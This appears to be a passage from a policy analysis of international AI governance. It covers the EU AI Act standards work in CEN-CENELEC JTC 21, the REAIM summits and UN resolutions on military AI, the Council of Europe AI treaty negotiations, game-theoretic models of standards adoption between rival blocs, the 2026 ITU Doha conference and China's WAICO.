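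To tell whether state direction or commercial interest better explains Chinese firms' positions, researchers could look at proposals that served China's political aims but cost some of those firms money. If the firms supported the proposals anyway, the state was probably directing them, whereas opposing the proposals or siding with foreign partners would be better explained by commercial interest.

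### The European drafting group

The best-documented case of a small group taking over AI standards comes from Europe. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, set up a joint AI committee, JTC 21, in 2021. The EU later asked them for standards to support its AI Act. A company that follows one of these standards is presumed to comply with the matching part of the law once the European Commission has approved the standard and cited it in the EU's Official Journal. This gives experts in a private committee considerable influence over what the Act requires in practice.

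The Commission had considered using an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI systems, to cover the Act's rules on quality management. It judged the standard unsuitable because its aims and concept of risk differed from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore had to write its own text.

By 2025 the work was badly late. A Commission review in February found problems with the drafts' level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. The Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2026. On 14–16 October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC adopted what they called exceptional measures to make the standards available by the end of 2026.

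According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the boards asked JTC 21 to form a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then see the drafts for information and final comments. After that, the public and national bodies could comment in a public enquiry, and the national bodies would also vote. If the result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the text without the usual final vote and leave the comments for the next edition.

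CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025), a summary by an international law firm, reports that several members of JTC 21 warned of serious unintended consequences. Critics said a smaller drafting circle and fewer steps weakened the principle of consensus. Supporters replied that the enquiry kept the process open and that the need was urgent. The fast-tracked drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, among the most politically sensitive subjects in the Act. ETUC's newsletter also reported concerns among working-group experts, and the chair of JTC 21 wrote an implementation plan to address them.

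The critics' strongest argument concerns how comments are handled. A national body that dislikes one clause must either vote against the whole standard or accept the clause until a later edition. Under the ISO and IEC procedure, it would normally get another vote if technical changes were made after the enquiry. Defenders respond that national bodies kept the power to reject any text the drafting group produces.

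Outsiders also can't tell whose employees were in the drafting group. The platform JTC 21 uses lists only the national body that appointed each expert, and its code of conduct prohibits participants from revealing one another's affiliations without consent when they use information from meetings. The European Ombudsman had already opened an inquiry into openness in September 2025, after a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. In its reply, the Commission argued that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

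### The effect on work shared with ISO and IEC

JTC 21 and SC 42 develop some standards together, with SC 42 in the lead. These cover keeping logs of what an AI system does, testing the robustness of neural networks and evaluating language systems, among other topics. Faster European procedures can't shorten an ISO ballot, and these projects continued on their own timetable. The draft on logging went to a three-month international vote in November 2025, according to ETUC.

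The measures still caused friction. *European standardization in flux* (Hennessy and Mügge, 2026) cites an MLex report whose headline referred to "international fallout" from the pause in consensus. A related decision of 30 September postponed until the end of the enquiries any new JTC 21 proposal that did not directly serve the EU's request, so new joint projects with SC 42 on other subjects would have to wait.

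The larger effect comes from writing separate European standards at all. China, the United States and Japan can vote on an SC 42 text but not on one that belongs only to JTC 21. Japan and Canada sent observers to JTC 21's Copenhagen meeting that November, which drew about 200 participants from 22 European countries. American companies with offices in Europe could still try to place experts through a European national body. Moving work from SC 42 to JTC 21 therefore reduces the influence of foreign national bodies more than that of multinational companies.

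### The European standards in late 2026

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first of the requested standards to reach a public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* gives the enquiry dates as 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* (2026). The new drafting group was not responsible for the draft, because the responsible working group had agreed on it unanimously on 14 October, the day the boards began their meeting.

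The other standards were further behind. According to ETUC's December 2025 newsletter, experts were still going through more than 400 requests to reconsider parts of the risk-management draft. JTC 21 expected the two drafts on trustworthiness to enter enquiry on 23 January and 11 February 2026, but the standards on datasets and bias did not yet have complete working drafts. The Commission had also asked for improvements to the cybersecurity draft, which the team was rewriting.

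EN 18286 took 255 days from the opening of its enquiry to adoption. At that pace, a draft that entered enquiry on 11 February would be adopted in late October, and any that entered after about 20 April would not be adopted by the end of 2026. The drafts on datasets and bias were therefore the most likely to be late, although the October measures were meant to speed up these stages. After adoption, officials still review each standard before deciding whether to cite it, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

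An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review. This removed much of the deadline pressure that had led CEN and CENELEC to shorten their procedure nine months earlier. The Commission had originally proposed making these duties depend on whether standards and other support were ready, so the committee's delays helped to postpone the deadline.

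### Whether expertise and money predict influence better than nationality

Small groups of experts probably do influence the drafting of standards. A project needs countries that will supply experts, and the European boards chose their drafting group from people who were already active. Commission officials blamed JTC 21's delays largely on a shortage of technical expertise, which gives the available experts more bargaining power. Small countries can also get leading roles. At Versailles, SC 42 chose Irish convenors for its groups on foundational standards and on trustworthiness, two of the subjects closest to regulation. Ireland hosts the European headquarters of several American technology companies, so corporate money may partly explain this, but the resolutions do not list the convenors' employers.

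Figures on who pays the committees' experts are scarce and disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory says a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. The Commission replied with a 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. That answer is only partly convincing, because independent consultants may have corporate clients and the survey counted experts, not their changes to the text. The Commission also argued that industry should have a central role, since companies use the standards and understand the technology.

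Funding alone does not give small groups influence. The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in all kinds of standards work. Small Business Standards, which receives about €1.65 million a year, leads the JTC 21 group on risk and quality management. The environmental group ECOS receives about €833,000, more than twice as much as the trade union confederation ETUC, but is much less active on AI. ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness and joins technical discussions. The grants show that public money can bring in people whom companies would not pay for, but the organisations also have to choose to put AI ahead of their other work.

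Nationality matters more in formal votes, where each country has one vote regardless of how much it spends. National bodies also decide which experts can take part. A company with experts on several delegations still needs those national bodies to vote for the result.

Legal authority can outweigh votes and drafting work in a standards committee. In late 2025 the European Commission had seven officials registered as observers in JTC 21, who could not vote and took no part in the drafting. They could still influence the texts, because the Commission decides which standards gain legal effect. Hennessy and Mügge argue that the EU can exert strong control over its standards bodies but may damage their legitimacy by doing so. The Commission ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 did not satisfy European law, even though the standard had already been through the full international procedure.

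## Small groups of states in intergovernmental bodies

Diplomats write principles documents, UN resolutions and treaties under looser rules than those of ISO and IEC, but here too a few participants do most of the work. A small group can draft a text before most governments have a position, host or chair the talks, agree on a text within a club and then invite others to sign, or threaten to stay out unless the text changes. Middle powers can draft, host and chair, which mostly takes diplomats' time and some money. A threat to stay out works only if the state's absence would matter to the others.

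### The REAIM summits

The Netherlands and South Korea have relied on drafting texts and hosting meetings for influence. In 2023 they started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Governments were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva, and *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025), from the Singapore school of international studies RSIS, explains that the founders wanted to cover military AI more broadly, including software that picks out targets or recommends a plan to a commander. Their choice of subject also gave them influence. Talks about "responsible" use assume that armed forces will use AI, which put governments that wanted a ban at a disadvantage from the start.

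| Summit | Governments attending | Endorsed the outcome | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | – | 50 to 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Over 90 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 85 | 45 | No | No |

The Seoul figures come from the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). About 30 of the governments at the summit, including China's, did not endorse the text, according to TRT World's *AI use in military gets endorsement from US, 59 others*. DW reports that the hosts did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine.

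Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* counted 35 signatures on the A Coruña declaration at the summit's close. The list in Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) has since reached 45, without Russia or India. RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) attributes the decline in support from earlier summits partly to a delay of several months and partly to Washington's worse relations with Beijing and Europe.

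The A Coruña summit lost signatories even though its text was not especially demanding. The text includes only two of the five core recommendations made by a commission linked to the summits. It omits a binding agreement on human control over the use of nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for dialogue and a central network of experts, the proposals that military powers were most likely to reject.

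Of the 35 US treaty allies, 28 endorsed the A Coruña text although the United States did not, so dependence on American protection did not decide the matter. Of the other 157 UN members, 17 endorsed it. The seven allies that did not include Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which all border Russia or Belarus and may be wary of any limit on their forces. But Finland, Norway and Ukraine, which also border Russia, endorsed it.

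### From the summits to the General Assembly

Two months after the Seoul summit, the Netherlands and South Korea submitted the first UN resolution on AI in the military domain. The General Assembly's First Committee approved it in November 2024 with 165 votes in favour. Russia and North Korea voted against it and six states abstained, according to Worthy News' *UN Backs Artificial Intelligence For Army* (2024). The article quotes the Dutch government as saying that the resolution grew out of the 2023 summit. The 2025 version passed by 167 to 5 after the United States switched its vote to no.

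As penholders, the two governments return with a new draft and decide who sees it and when. In 2025 they worked with a core group of states, and by the time they presented the draft, 63 other members had joined as co-sponsors, according to a United Nations transcript. About a third of the membership had therefore committed to the text before the committee voted, which makes it harder for an opponent to rewrite.

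Of the 167 states that voted for the 2025 resolution, at least 122 were not among the 45 that endorsed the A Coruña text two months later. The resolution asked for little beyond a three-day exchange of views in 2026, whereas the A Coruña signatories accepted 20 principles, including clear chains of command and human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. Endorsing a summit text also takes more effort, because the national government has to decide to do it, while UN delegates routinely vote on many resolutions.

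The exchange took place in Geneva in June 2026. According to Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026), the United States stayed away and Russia's representative opposed any binding measures. Participants largely agreed only that they should keep talking, and South Korea's ambassador proposed that states use the following months to prepare next steps for the Assembly. By drafting the resolution, the two founders had put the subject on the UN's agenda and kept it there, but this had not produced any limits on military AI.

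### Chairing the talks

A chair decides which draft the delegates discuss, who speaks, and when a disagreement is small enough to set aside. In 2018 the OECD formed a group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions and campaign groups to prepare principles on AI. The South Korean official Wonki Min chaired the group, which met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. In May 2019 the OECD's 36 members at the time adopted the Recommendation on AI, and six other countries joined them. A month later the G20, which includes China and Russia, endorsed principles drawn from it.

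It is hard to say how much South Korea contributed to this. A chair succeeds by finding words that everyone accepts, so the final text is unlikely to contain a clause that is recognisably South Korea's, and the OECD's members were already similar. The chair may have had more effect on how quickly members agreed. South Korea also gained a reputation as a host, and in 2024 it held both the REAIM summit and a general summit on AI.

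Spain and Costa Rica co-facilitated the UN resolution that created the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. Co-facilitators consult all delegations and revise the draft until nobody objects. Neither country has a large AI industry, so neither appeared to be writing rules for its own companies. Spain belongs to the EU, which stressed the panel's scientific independence, and Costa Rica belongs to the G77, which wanted "full inclusion of developing countries" and more help with capacity-building. When the Assembly adopted the text in August 2025, speakers for both groups welcomed it, and Iraq's delegate said that the G77 had shown "considerable flexibility", according to the United Nations.

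Russia's 2026 resolution on the same panel and dialogue, by contrast, had only four co-sponsors, and 57 states voted against it. Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Egypt, Iran and Qatar among its 79 supporters. The text may have been more contentious than the one Spain and Costa Rica produced, but who drafted it probably also mattered. Neutral brokers also have little to offer a government that changes its mind. Six months after Spain and Costa Rica got their text adopted without a vote, the United States voted against the panel's members.

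### Clubs that write first and invite later

Japan launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, during its G7 presidency. By the end of October the G7 had agreed guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. In May 2024 Japan opened a Friends Group for governments that supported the process. It began with 49 countries and regions, most of them OECD members, and now has more than 50.

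The club gets its influence by settling the text before outsiders are asked to sign. Suppose seven club members want a text at 4 on a strictness scale from 0 to 10, and 20 outsiders want one at 7. If all 27 negotiated together and the median position won, the text would be at 7. Instead, the club publishes a text at 4, and each outsider compares it with having no text. If the outsiders prefer any text within 3 points of their own position to none, all 20 will sign. The list of signatories then shows 27 governments in agreement, although 20 of them wanted a stricter text.

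Joining the Friends Group also commits a government to very little, because the code is voluntary and addressed to companies. The same is true of Pax Silica, whose declaration is not binding. A large Friends Group therefore shows that many governments found the G7's text acceptable and wanted to be associated with the other members.

At the UN, the United States and China lead rival groups of friends built around their 2024 resolutions, the United States with Morocco and China with Zambia. These groups are looser than the G7. They have no finished text for newcomers to sign, and members use them mainly to exchange views and recruit support. Having an African partner helps each power present its programme as something other than a great-power project. Morocco was an easy choice because it had been a first sponsor of the American resolution. Zambia had been a first sponsor of both resolutions.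 China is also Zambia's largest official creditor, so debt as well as interest in AI may have influenced Zambia's decision.

### The price of an American signature

The best-documented threats were made at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU. In 2022 it began negotiating the first binding international treaty on AI. Only its members could vote, while the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico took part as observers. The United States therefore had influence largely because the other delegations wanted it to sign.

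In September 2022 the United States proposed that only potential parties to the Council of Europe's AI treaty should join the drafting group, which would exclude companies and campaigners. Canada and Britain supported the idea. According to ICC's *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a report by a business observer, the committee never formally approved the proposal, but the minutes recorded it as approved. When delegates discussed the matter again in January 2023, Slovenia, Austria and others spoke up for outside expertise. Britain and the EU then suggested keeping the closed group, and the other delegations agreed. The official *List of Decisions* (Council of Europe, 2023) records only that the committee decided "not to revise" its earlier decision.

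Accounts differ on why governments negotiated drafts of the convention without campaigners present. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a Euractiv report that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Euractiv's anonymous sources also said that Washington had pressed the secretariat, which wanted the American signature. Officials interviewed by Hoxtell (2025) for *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* cited speed and earlier leaks. Campaigners had attended every meeting of the preparatory committee for two years, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Council of Europe Creates a Black Box for AI Policy*, but could now comment on drafts only after governments had negotiated them.

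The larger dispute was over private companies. The first draft covered only public bodies. The EU wanted the treaty to cover companies too, unless a state opted out, while the United States wanted them left out unless a state opted in. US negotiators said their government could not otherwise sign, because Congress had passed no law letting the administration regulate private AI in general. By January 2024 the talks had stalled, and the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and Britain were threatening not to sign, according to Akin's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024). The final text lets each party choose how to deal with companies but requires it to declare its choice.

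The United States wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly to stop governments with poor human rights records from joining without accepting limits on their security services. The European Commission had no mandate from EU members to agree to that, and the treaty exempts national security. Each side prevailed on the point where its own law or mandate prevented it from conceding, which suggests that a threat to stay out is most convincing when the negotiator visibly can't accept the alternative.

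A government can also block a text without leaving if the forum works by consensus. A few military powers did this in Geneva to hold off the binding rules on autonomous weapons that nearly 100 states wanted, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

Whether the Europeans made a good bargain depends on how likely the United States was to ratify the treaty after signing it. Suppose a strict treaty without the United States is worth 6 to them. A weak treaty is worth 8 if the United States ratifies it and 4 if it does not. If q is the chance of ratification, the weak treaty is worth 4 + 4q on average, so the concession benefits them only if q is above one half.

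All five governments that had threatened to stay away signed, but none has ratified. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The treaty is not yet in force because it needs five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members. The United States is unlikely to ratify for now because the current administration is hostile to outside rules on AI.

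Hoxtell reports that Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members themselves preferred a Council of Europe AI treaty that many states could join to a demanding one with few parties. The EU's AI Act would bind companies in Europe in any case, so these governments lost less than campaigners did from a less demanding treaty. Critics see the outcome as a surrender. De Capitani compares the public drafts in *The CoE Convention on AI* and finds that an article on prohibited practices and a clear separation of risk levels had disappeared by December 2023.

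### Whether small groups create agreement

A long list of supporters doesn't show that a group persuaded anyone. If 100 governments would have accepted much the same text from any drafter, and 20 more joined because of the group's efforts, the group deserves credit for only the 20. Records of when each government joined help a little to distinguish these two kinds of supporters.

| Resolution | Early sponsors | Final support |
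|---|---|---|
| American, on civilian AI, 2024 | 55 | 124 sponsors |
| Chinese, on capacity-building, 2024 | 28 | Over 140 sponsors |
| Dutch and Korean, on military AI, 2025 | 63 and a core group | 167 votes |
| Russian, on the UN panel and dialogue, 2026 | 5 | 79 votes |

Early sponsors tend to resemble the drafter, as they did for the American and Chinese texts, while later ones are more mixed. China began with about half as many sponsors as the United States and finished with more, so the number of early sponsors is a poor guide to the final number. Governments that join late already know that the text will pass, and many probably sign because it places no obligations on them.

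The Council of Europe's treaty also seems to have attracted only states that were already willing to cooperate. Apart from the EU, all 20 states that have signed it either belong to the organisation or took part in the talks as non-members. The drafters weakened the text partly to attract a wider membership, but no other government has joined yet.

Small groups of states can set the terms of debate for other states. China's 2024 resolution borrowed the American definition of trustworthy AI, and the Council of Europe's definition of an AI system closely follows the OECD's. When the Netherlands and South Korea began their work on military AI, the talks in Geneva covered only autonomous weapons. Three years later, military AI as a whole had its own UN resolution and its own meeting. When a subject is new to most diplomats, a first draft may shape positions that states would otherwise have formed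 differently or not at all.

But agreeing on a text has not kept governments aligned. China endorsed the first REAIM text and declined the second, though it voted for the UN resolution that followed. The United States endorsed the first two and declined the third, from the A Coruña summit. Britain, Kenya, the Netherlands and Singapore, which co-hosted the Seoul summit, all endorsed the A Coruña text as well. Working together on the summit may have strengthened their commitment, or the founders may have picked co-hosts that were already committed, and the attendance lists can't show which. Comparing the views that governments sent to the UN before the 2025 resolution with their later votes and signatures would be a better test.

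### Exclusion and speed

When a small group of states writes the rules, most of the world may be left to accept or refuse them. In 2024, a UN advisory body examined seven international AI initiatives and found that 118 countries had joined none of them and only the G7 members had joined all seven. Natorski observes that only a few states take part continuously in the most important talks. The A Coruña text (REAIM, 2026) stresses the need to build skills and policies in regions that lack them, but only four of Africa's 54 UN members endorsed it.

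When states are absent from negotiations, this affects the content of the resulting texts as well as the states' dignity. Poorer governments care most about access to AI and help in using it. The texts they helped negotiate, such as the 2024 UN resolutions, give these subjects much more space than the G7's code for developers of advanced systems does.

Defenders of small groups answer that wide bodies are too slow. The G7 agreed on its code in about five months. The UN took 17 months from promising its scientific panel to appointing the members. UN member states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 and now have until 2028 to agree on rules. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Network architecture for global AI policy* that no single body can keep up with AI and that like-minded states can cooperate most deeply, because wider groups share less common ground. They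 recommend starting with a core group and expanding it, and they think the core for military AI must be the United States and China. The Dutch and Korean resolution won 167 votes without the United States, but it limits nobody's weapons, so their point about the core still holds for real restrictions.

Speed seems to depend more on what a text demands than on how many states negotiate it. The First Committee approved the Dutch and Korean resolution within two months of the Seoul summit, and UNESCO's members adopted a text on AI ethics little more than a year after its first draft. The Council of Europe, with far fewer states than the UN, spent two years on a treaty that is still not in force. Small groups also gain some of their speed by leaving out the governments most likely to object, but those governments raise their objections later, when they are asked to sign.

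Poorer states also have their own groups. *Pragmatic pluralism* (Turobov, Coyle and Harding, 2025) analyses 327 documents on AI from the African Union, the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, the Pacific trade forum APEC and the G20. It finds the same ten priorities in all four and argues that power lies increasingly in convening the discussion. ASEAN, for instance, works with American, Chinese and Indian initiatives at once so that none dominates. The study does not show whether any outside power changed its rules as a result. APEC and the G20 also include the United States and several other rich countries, so they only partly answer the charge of exclusion.

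The Dutch and Korean approach partly answers both complaints. The founders wrote quickly in a small group, then took the subject to the Assembly, where every state could propose changes and vote. The wider support came with less substance, since most states agreed only to an invitation to a three-day meeting.

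## Whether opposed blocs can still agree on shared standards

Rival governments have often accepted the same AI texts because those texts required little of them. Technical standards require more, because firms redesign products to meet them and may depend for years on whoever wrote them. Agreement on standards is therefore stronger evidence that opposed states can accept common rules.

Some observers expect the rivalry between the United States and China to divide AI standards into competing systems. They reason that a government that refuses to sell chips to a rival will not let its own firms depend on the rival's specifications. Other countries would then have to choose one system or pay for both. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a commentary on Chinese policy, already describes "two divergent paths", with a new Chinese-led organisation on one and American export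 controls on the other.

Others expect countries to keep cooperating on technical matters even as politics divides them on other issues. Engineers in both countries want their products to work together and their tests to give the same results, even when their governments are on bad terms. Cihon (2019) expressed a similar hope before the current chip controls, arguing that AI needed a coordinated global response and that existing international standards bodies could support one.

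### Experts, governments and what they argue about

In *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, von Ingersleben-Seip (2023) found that technical experts from rival states, including the United States and China, readily worked together on AI standards in transnational standards organisations. But governments were much less willing to cooperate on global ethical standards in international organisations.

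She explains the difference with three variables: actors, issues and games. The actors are an organisation's members. Engineers who work for companies usually want a large market, while diplomats have instructions from a ministry. The issues are the subjects on which an organisation tries to set standards, such as how to measure a system's error rate or whether police may scan faces in a crowd. The games are the patterns of incentives members face in a given type of organisation. In some games, everyone loses if talks fail, and in others one side is content without an agreement.

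Von Ingersleben-Seip describes her empirical analysis as preliminary. Her main comparison also changes all three variables at once, since it compares experts working on technical questions with governments working on ethical ones. It therefore can't show whether the experts cooperated because they were experts or because the questions were easy. Cases that mix these pairings are more informative.

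| | Mostly technical question | Question about values or state conduct |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | SC 42 projects on testing and terminology continue, with American and Chinese participants | SC 42 published an overview of ethical concerns in 2022, but it sets no requirements |
| Governments | ITU members agreed in November 2026 to support AI standards | Governments divided over the UN's AI panel and over autonomous weapons |

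These cases suggest that agreement depends more on the issue than on who is negotiating. Governments could agree on a technical question, while experts who took up an ethical one produced a technical report, which only gives information. But there are only one or two examples of each combination of issue and actor, and the agreements within each combination differ in how much they require.

### How distrust can remove the reason to agree

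Countries that disagree about the best format still have a reason to settle on one, as the earlier example of two camera formats showed, but distrust can remove that reason. Suppose blocs A and B each have a draft standard for how AI agents from different companies identify themselves to one another. If both blocs use A's standard, A gains 4 and B gains 2. If both use B's, the gains are reversed. If each keeps its own, each gains 1.

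An outcome is stable if neither bloc could do better by changing only its own choice. Either common standard is stable, because a bloc that dropped its rival's standard for its own would see its payoff fall from 2 to 1. Separate standards are unstable, because either bloc could raise its payoff from 1 to 2 by adopting the other's standard.

If a bloc relies on its rival's standard, its payoff falls by 3. This represents the danger that the rival will withdraw patent licences, stop supplying parts or know of a weakness it can exploit.

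| Outcome | A and B without distrust | A and B with distrust | Stable with distrust? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use A's standard | 4 and 2 | 4 and −1 | No |
| Both use B's standard | 2 and 4 | −1 and 4 | No |
| Each keeps its own | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |

With a cost of 3, the bloc that relies on its rival now gets 2 − 3 = −1. It would get 1 from its own standard, so separate standards are the only stable outcome. The same is true for any cost c greater than 1, because relying on the rival is worth 2 − c, which is less than 1.

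The blocs split only if both fear the other's standard. If A bears a security loss of 3 under B's standard and B bears none under A's, A will refuse B's standard, but A's own standard is still stable, with payoffs of 4 for A and 2 for B. One-sided fear therefore leads to agreement on the fearful bloc's standard, which gives governments a reason to exaggerate their security concerns.

Even then, the blocs could sometimes agree on a common standard through bargaining. With a cost of 3, a common standard is worth 3 in total (4 − 1), and separate standards are worth 2. Compared with separate standards, using A's standard would leave A 3 better off and B 2 worse off. A could compensate B with something worth between 2 and 3, perhaps by waiving licence fees, and both would be better off. No such deal exists once the cost reaches 4, because the common standard is then worth no more in total than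 separate ones. Rivals may also doubt that the other side will keep providing the compensation.

Opposed blocs can write a standard together instead of adopting a rival's. If a joint text is worth 3 to each bloc, and each still sees a risk of k in it, both will use it as long as 3 − k is greater than 1, so k can be anything below 2. That is about twice the distrust at which they would still accept a rival's standard. The risk is probably also smaller, since engineers from both blocs have argued over every clause. This is a good reason to expect SC 42 to last through a period when neither power would accept a text written entirely by the other.

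Nobody can measure these payoffs directly, but past disputes show that relying on another state's standard can be risky. In the 2010s the US National Security Agency proposed two encryption methods, Simon and Speck, as international standards. Reuters reported in 2017 that experts from Germany, Japan, Israel and other countries suspected the agency of promoting them because it knew how to break them. The ISO and IEC committee responsible for encryption dropped the work in 2018, even though the question was technical and several of the doubters came from countries friendly to the United States.

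### The ITU conference in Doha

The ITU's highest decision-making body, the Plenipotentiary Conference, meets every four years. The latest one, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026, had to decide what to do with the ITU's main resolution on AI, *Resolution 214* (2022). The previous conference adopted that resolution in Bucharest, and it deals with AI as it relates to telecommunications and information technology. *Resolution 101* (2024) applies it to the ITU's standards work.

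A week before the conference, the telecommunications consultant Anthony Rutkowski wrote in the CircleID post *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution* that members had submitted six proposals to change the 2022 resolution. The five he considered modest came from Australia, the African Telecommunication Union, the Arab states, the European regulators' group CEPT, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

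The more radical American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", removed references to shared concerns and prohibited ITU work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. The New Indian Express' *Trump renames artificial intelligence as 'super intelligence', rejects international regulation of AI* (2026) reports that President Trump had adopted the new name in September, when he also rejected international supervision of the technology. Yet the United States had helped to start the resolution in 2022, when delegates merged a joint US-Canadian proposal with a European one. The American position changed with the government, as it did in the dispute over the UN's scientific panel.

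The joint Asian proposal is somewhat surprising if security concerns drive alignment. India fears China and had joined Pax Silica, the American supply-chain group, nine months earlier, yet it was willing to put its name beside China's on a text about AI and telecommunications. The proposal was modest, which probably made this easier.

The conference ended in consensus. The ITU's summary, which IT-Online reprinted, lists three aims for AI: to promote its "secure and interoperable use", to support international standards and good practice that make networks more efficient and resilient, and to help developing countries build skills. The list does not include governance, regulation or ethics. The summary also still uses the term "AI" rather than "super intelligence". The United States may have lost the argument over the name but won much of the narrow scope it wanted. Or perhaps nobody had pushed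 for a broader scope, since the 2022 resolution was already about telecommunications.

Outsiders can't yet decide between these interpretations. The ITU posted the provisional texts on 27 November but restricts access to authorised users, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. The public knows what members disputed and roughly what they agreed, but not which phrases delegates dropped to reach agreement. Comparing the adopted resolution with the six proposals would quickly settle the matter.

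Of the ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended the Doha conference and 158 signed the Final Acts, its collected decisions. That is 88 percent of those present, compared with the 62 percent (89 of 144 states) that backed the 2012 telecommunications treaty. The comparison somewhat overstates agreement at Doha, because the 2012 vote centred on one divisive question, the ITU's role in the internet. The Final Acts cover many subjects, including submarine cables and communications on the Moon, so a state's signature does not show that it supported the AI resolution in particular.

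Members also still disagreed about that treaty. Before the conference, some proposed reopening negotiations on it and others proposed ending its review. The Internet Society, a non-profit that supports the way the internet is currently run, opposed new talks, citing the 2012 division. The ITU's closing announcement doesn't explain how the conference dealt with the dispute.

The United States and China both still want a place in the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the main intergovernmental body for telecommunications. Members elected both countries to the ITU Council, which governs between conferences, for 2027 to 2030, and gave each a seat on the board that handles disputes over radio frequencies (Business News This Week's *ITU elects members of ITU Council and Radio Regulations Board* (2026)). They also re-elected Doreen Bogdan-Martin, an American, as secretary-general. Despite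 its hostility to international AI governance, the Trump administration has evidently not left the ITU.

In the same month, governments divided 79 to 57 over Russia's resolution on AI development, and the talks on autonomous weapons ended with two more years of discussion. Consensus rules don't explain the difference, because the weapons talks also used them, as Jamaica Gleaner's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026) points out. The subject seems to explain it better, which fits von Ingersleben-Seip's account. But the members in Doha agreed only that the ITU should support AI standards, which is the easiest part of agreeing on standards. They did not choose between a Chinese and an American specification. The harder choices will come in the ITU's study groups, where Huawei's New IP proposal met Western opposition in 2020.

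### A standard that both powers use

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on managing AI systems, is stronger evidence of cooperation than the Doha resolution because it is a specific text that firms can follow. The American and Chinese national bodies both take part in SC 42, which wrote it. China issued an identical text as a national standard, GB/T 45081, in 2024, and Japan adopted the international standard in 2025. In the United States, Amazon's cloud business and the AI developer Anthropic were certified early.

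The standard probably spread across rival states because relying on it involves little risk (in the game, c is close to zero). It requires an organisation to assign responsibility for its AI systems, assess their risks, keep records and correct problems. It doesn't specify the design of any product, so a foreign government can't hide a technical weakness in it or cut off the supply of a part. A Chinese firm can also hire an auditor in China.

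The spread of an AI management standard is limited evidence of agreement between blocs, because each organisation largely decides for itself which risks it will accept. A company that sells facial recognition to police and one that refuses to can both be certified if they follow their own procedures. National adoption doesn't oblige anyone to use the standard, and a certificate may mean less abroad if buyers don't trust the auditor. Figures on certificates by country, and on how often buyers in one bloc accept certificates from the other, would be better evidence of agreement than the number of governments that have adopted the standard.

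The EU broke with the standard more clearly than the United States or China did when its committees wrote their own text for the AI Act. They did so because the Act has its own definition of risk, not out of fear of either power. A firm that sells both in Europe and elsewhere may now have to work with two texts. The United States can therefore end up sharing a standard with a rival, China, while its European allies use a different one.

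### China's World AI Cooperation Organization

China has meanwhile created its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Beijing proposed it in 2025 but failed to win formal approval that year, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO has its headquarters. They included Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Venezuela and Brazil, ten African countries and 12 Asian ones. Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental body outside the UN system.

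*China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization* (Mchunu, 2026) reports from a foreign ministry briefing that WAICO's founding membership has since risen to 38 and that China's legislature ratified the agreement in November. The ministry said China was taking the lead in ratifying, which suggests that many other members had yet to do so. The Russian business site Klerk.ru reports that the agreement took effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for the Russian government's acceptance, so the date may apply only to Russia. Members have held a first summit in Beijing.

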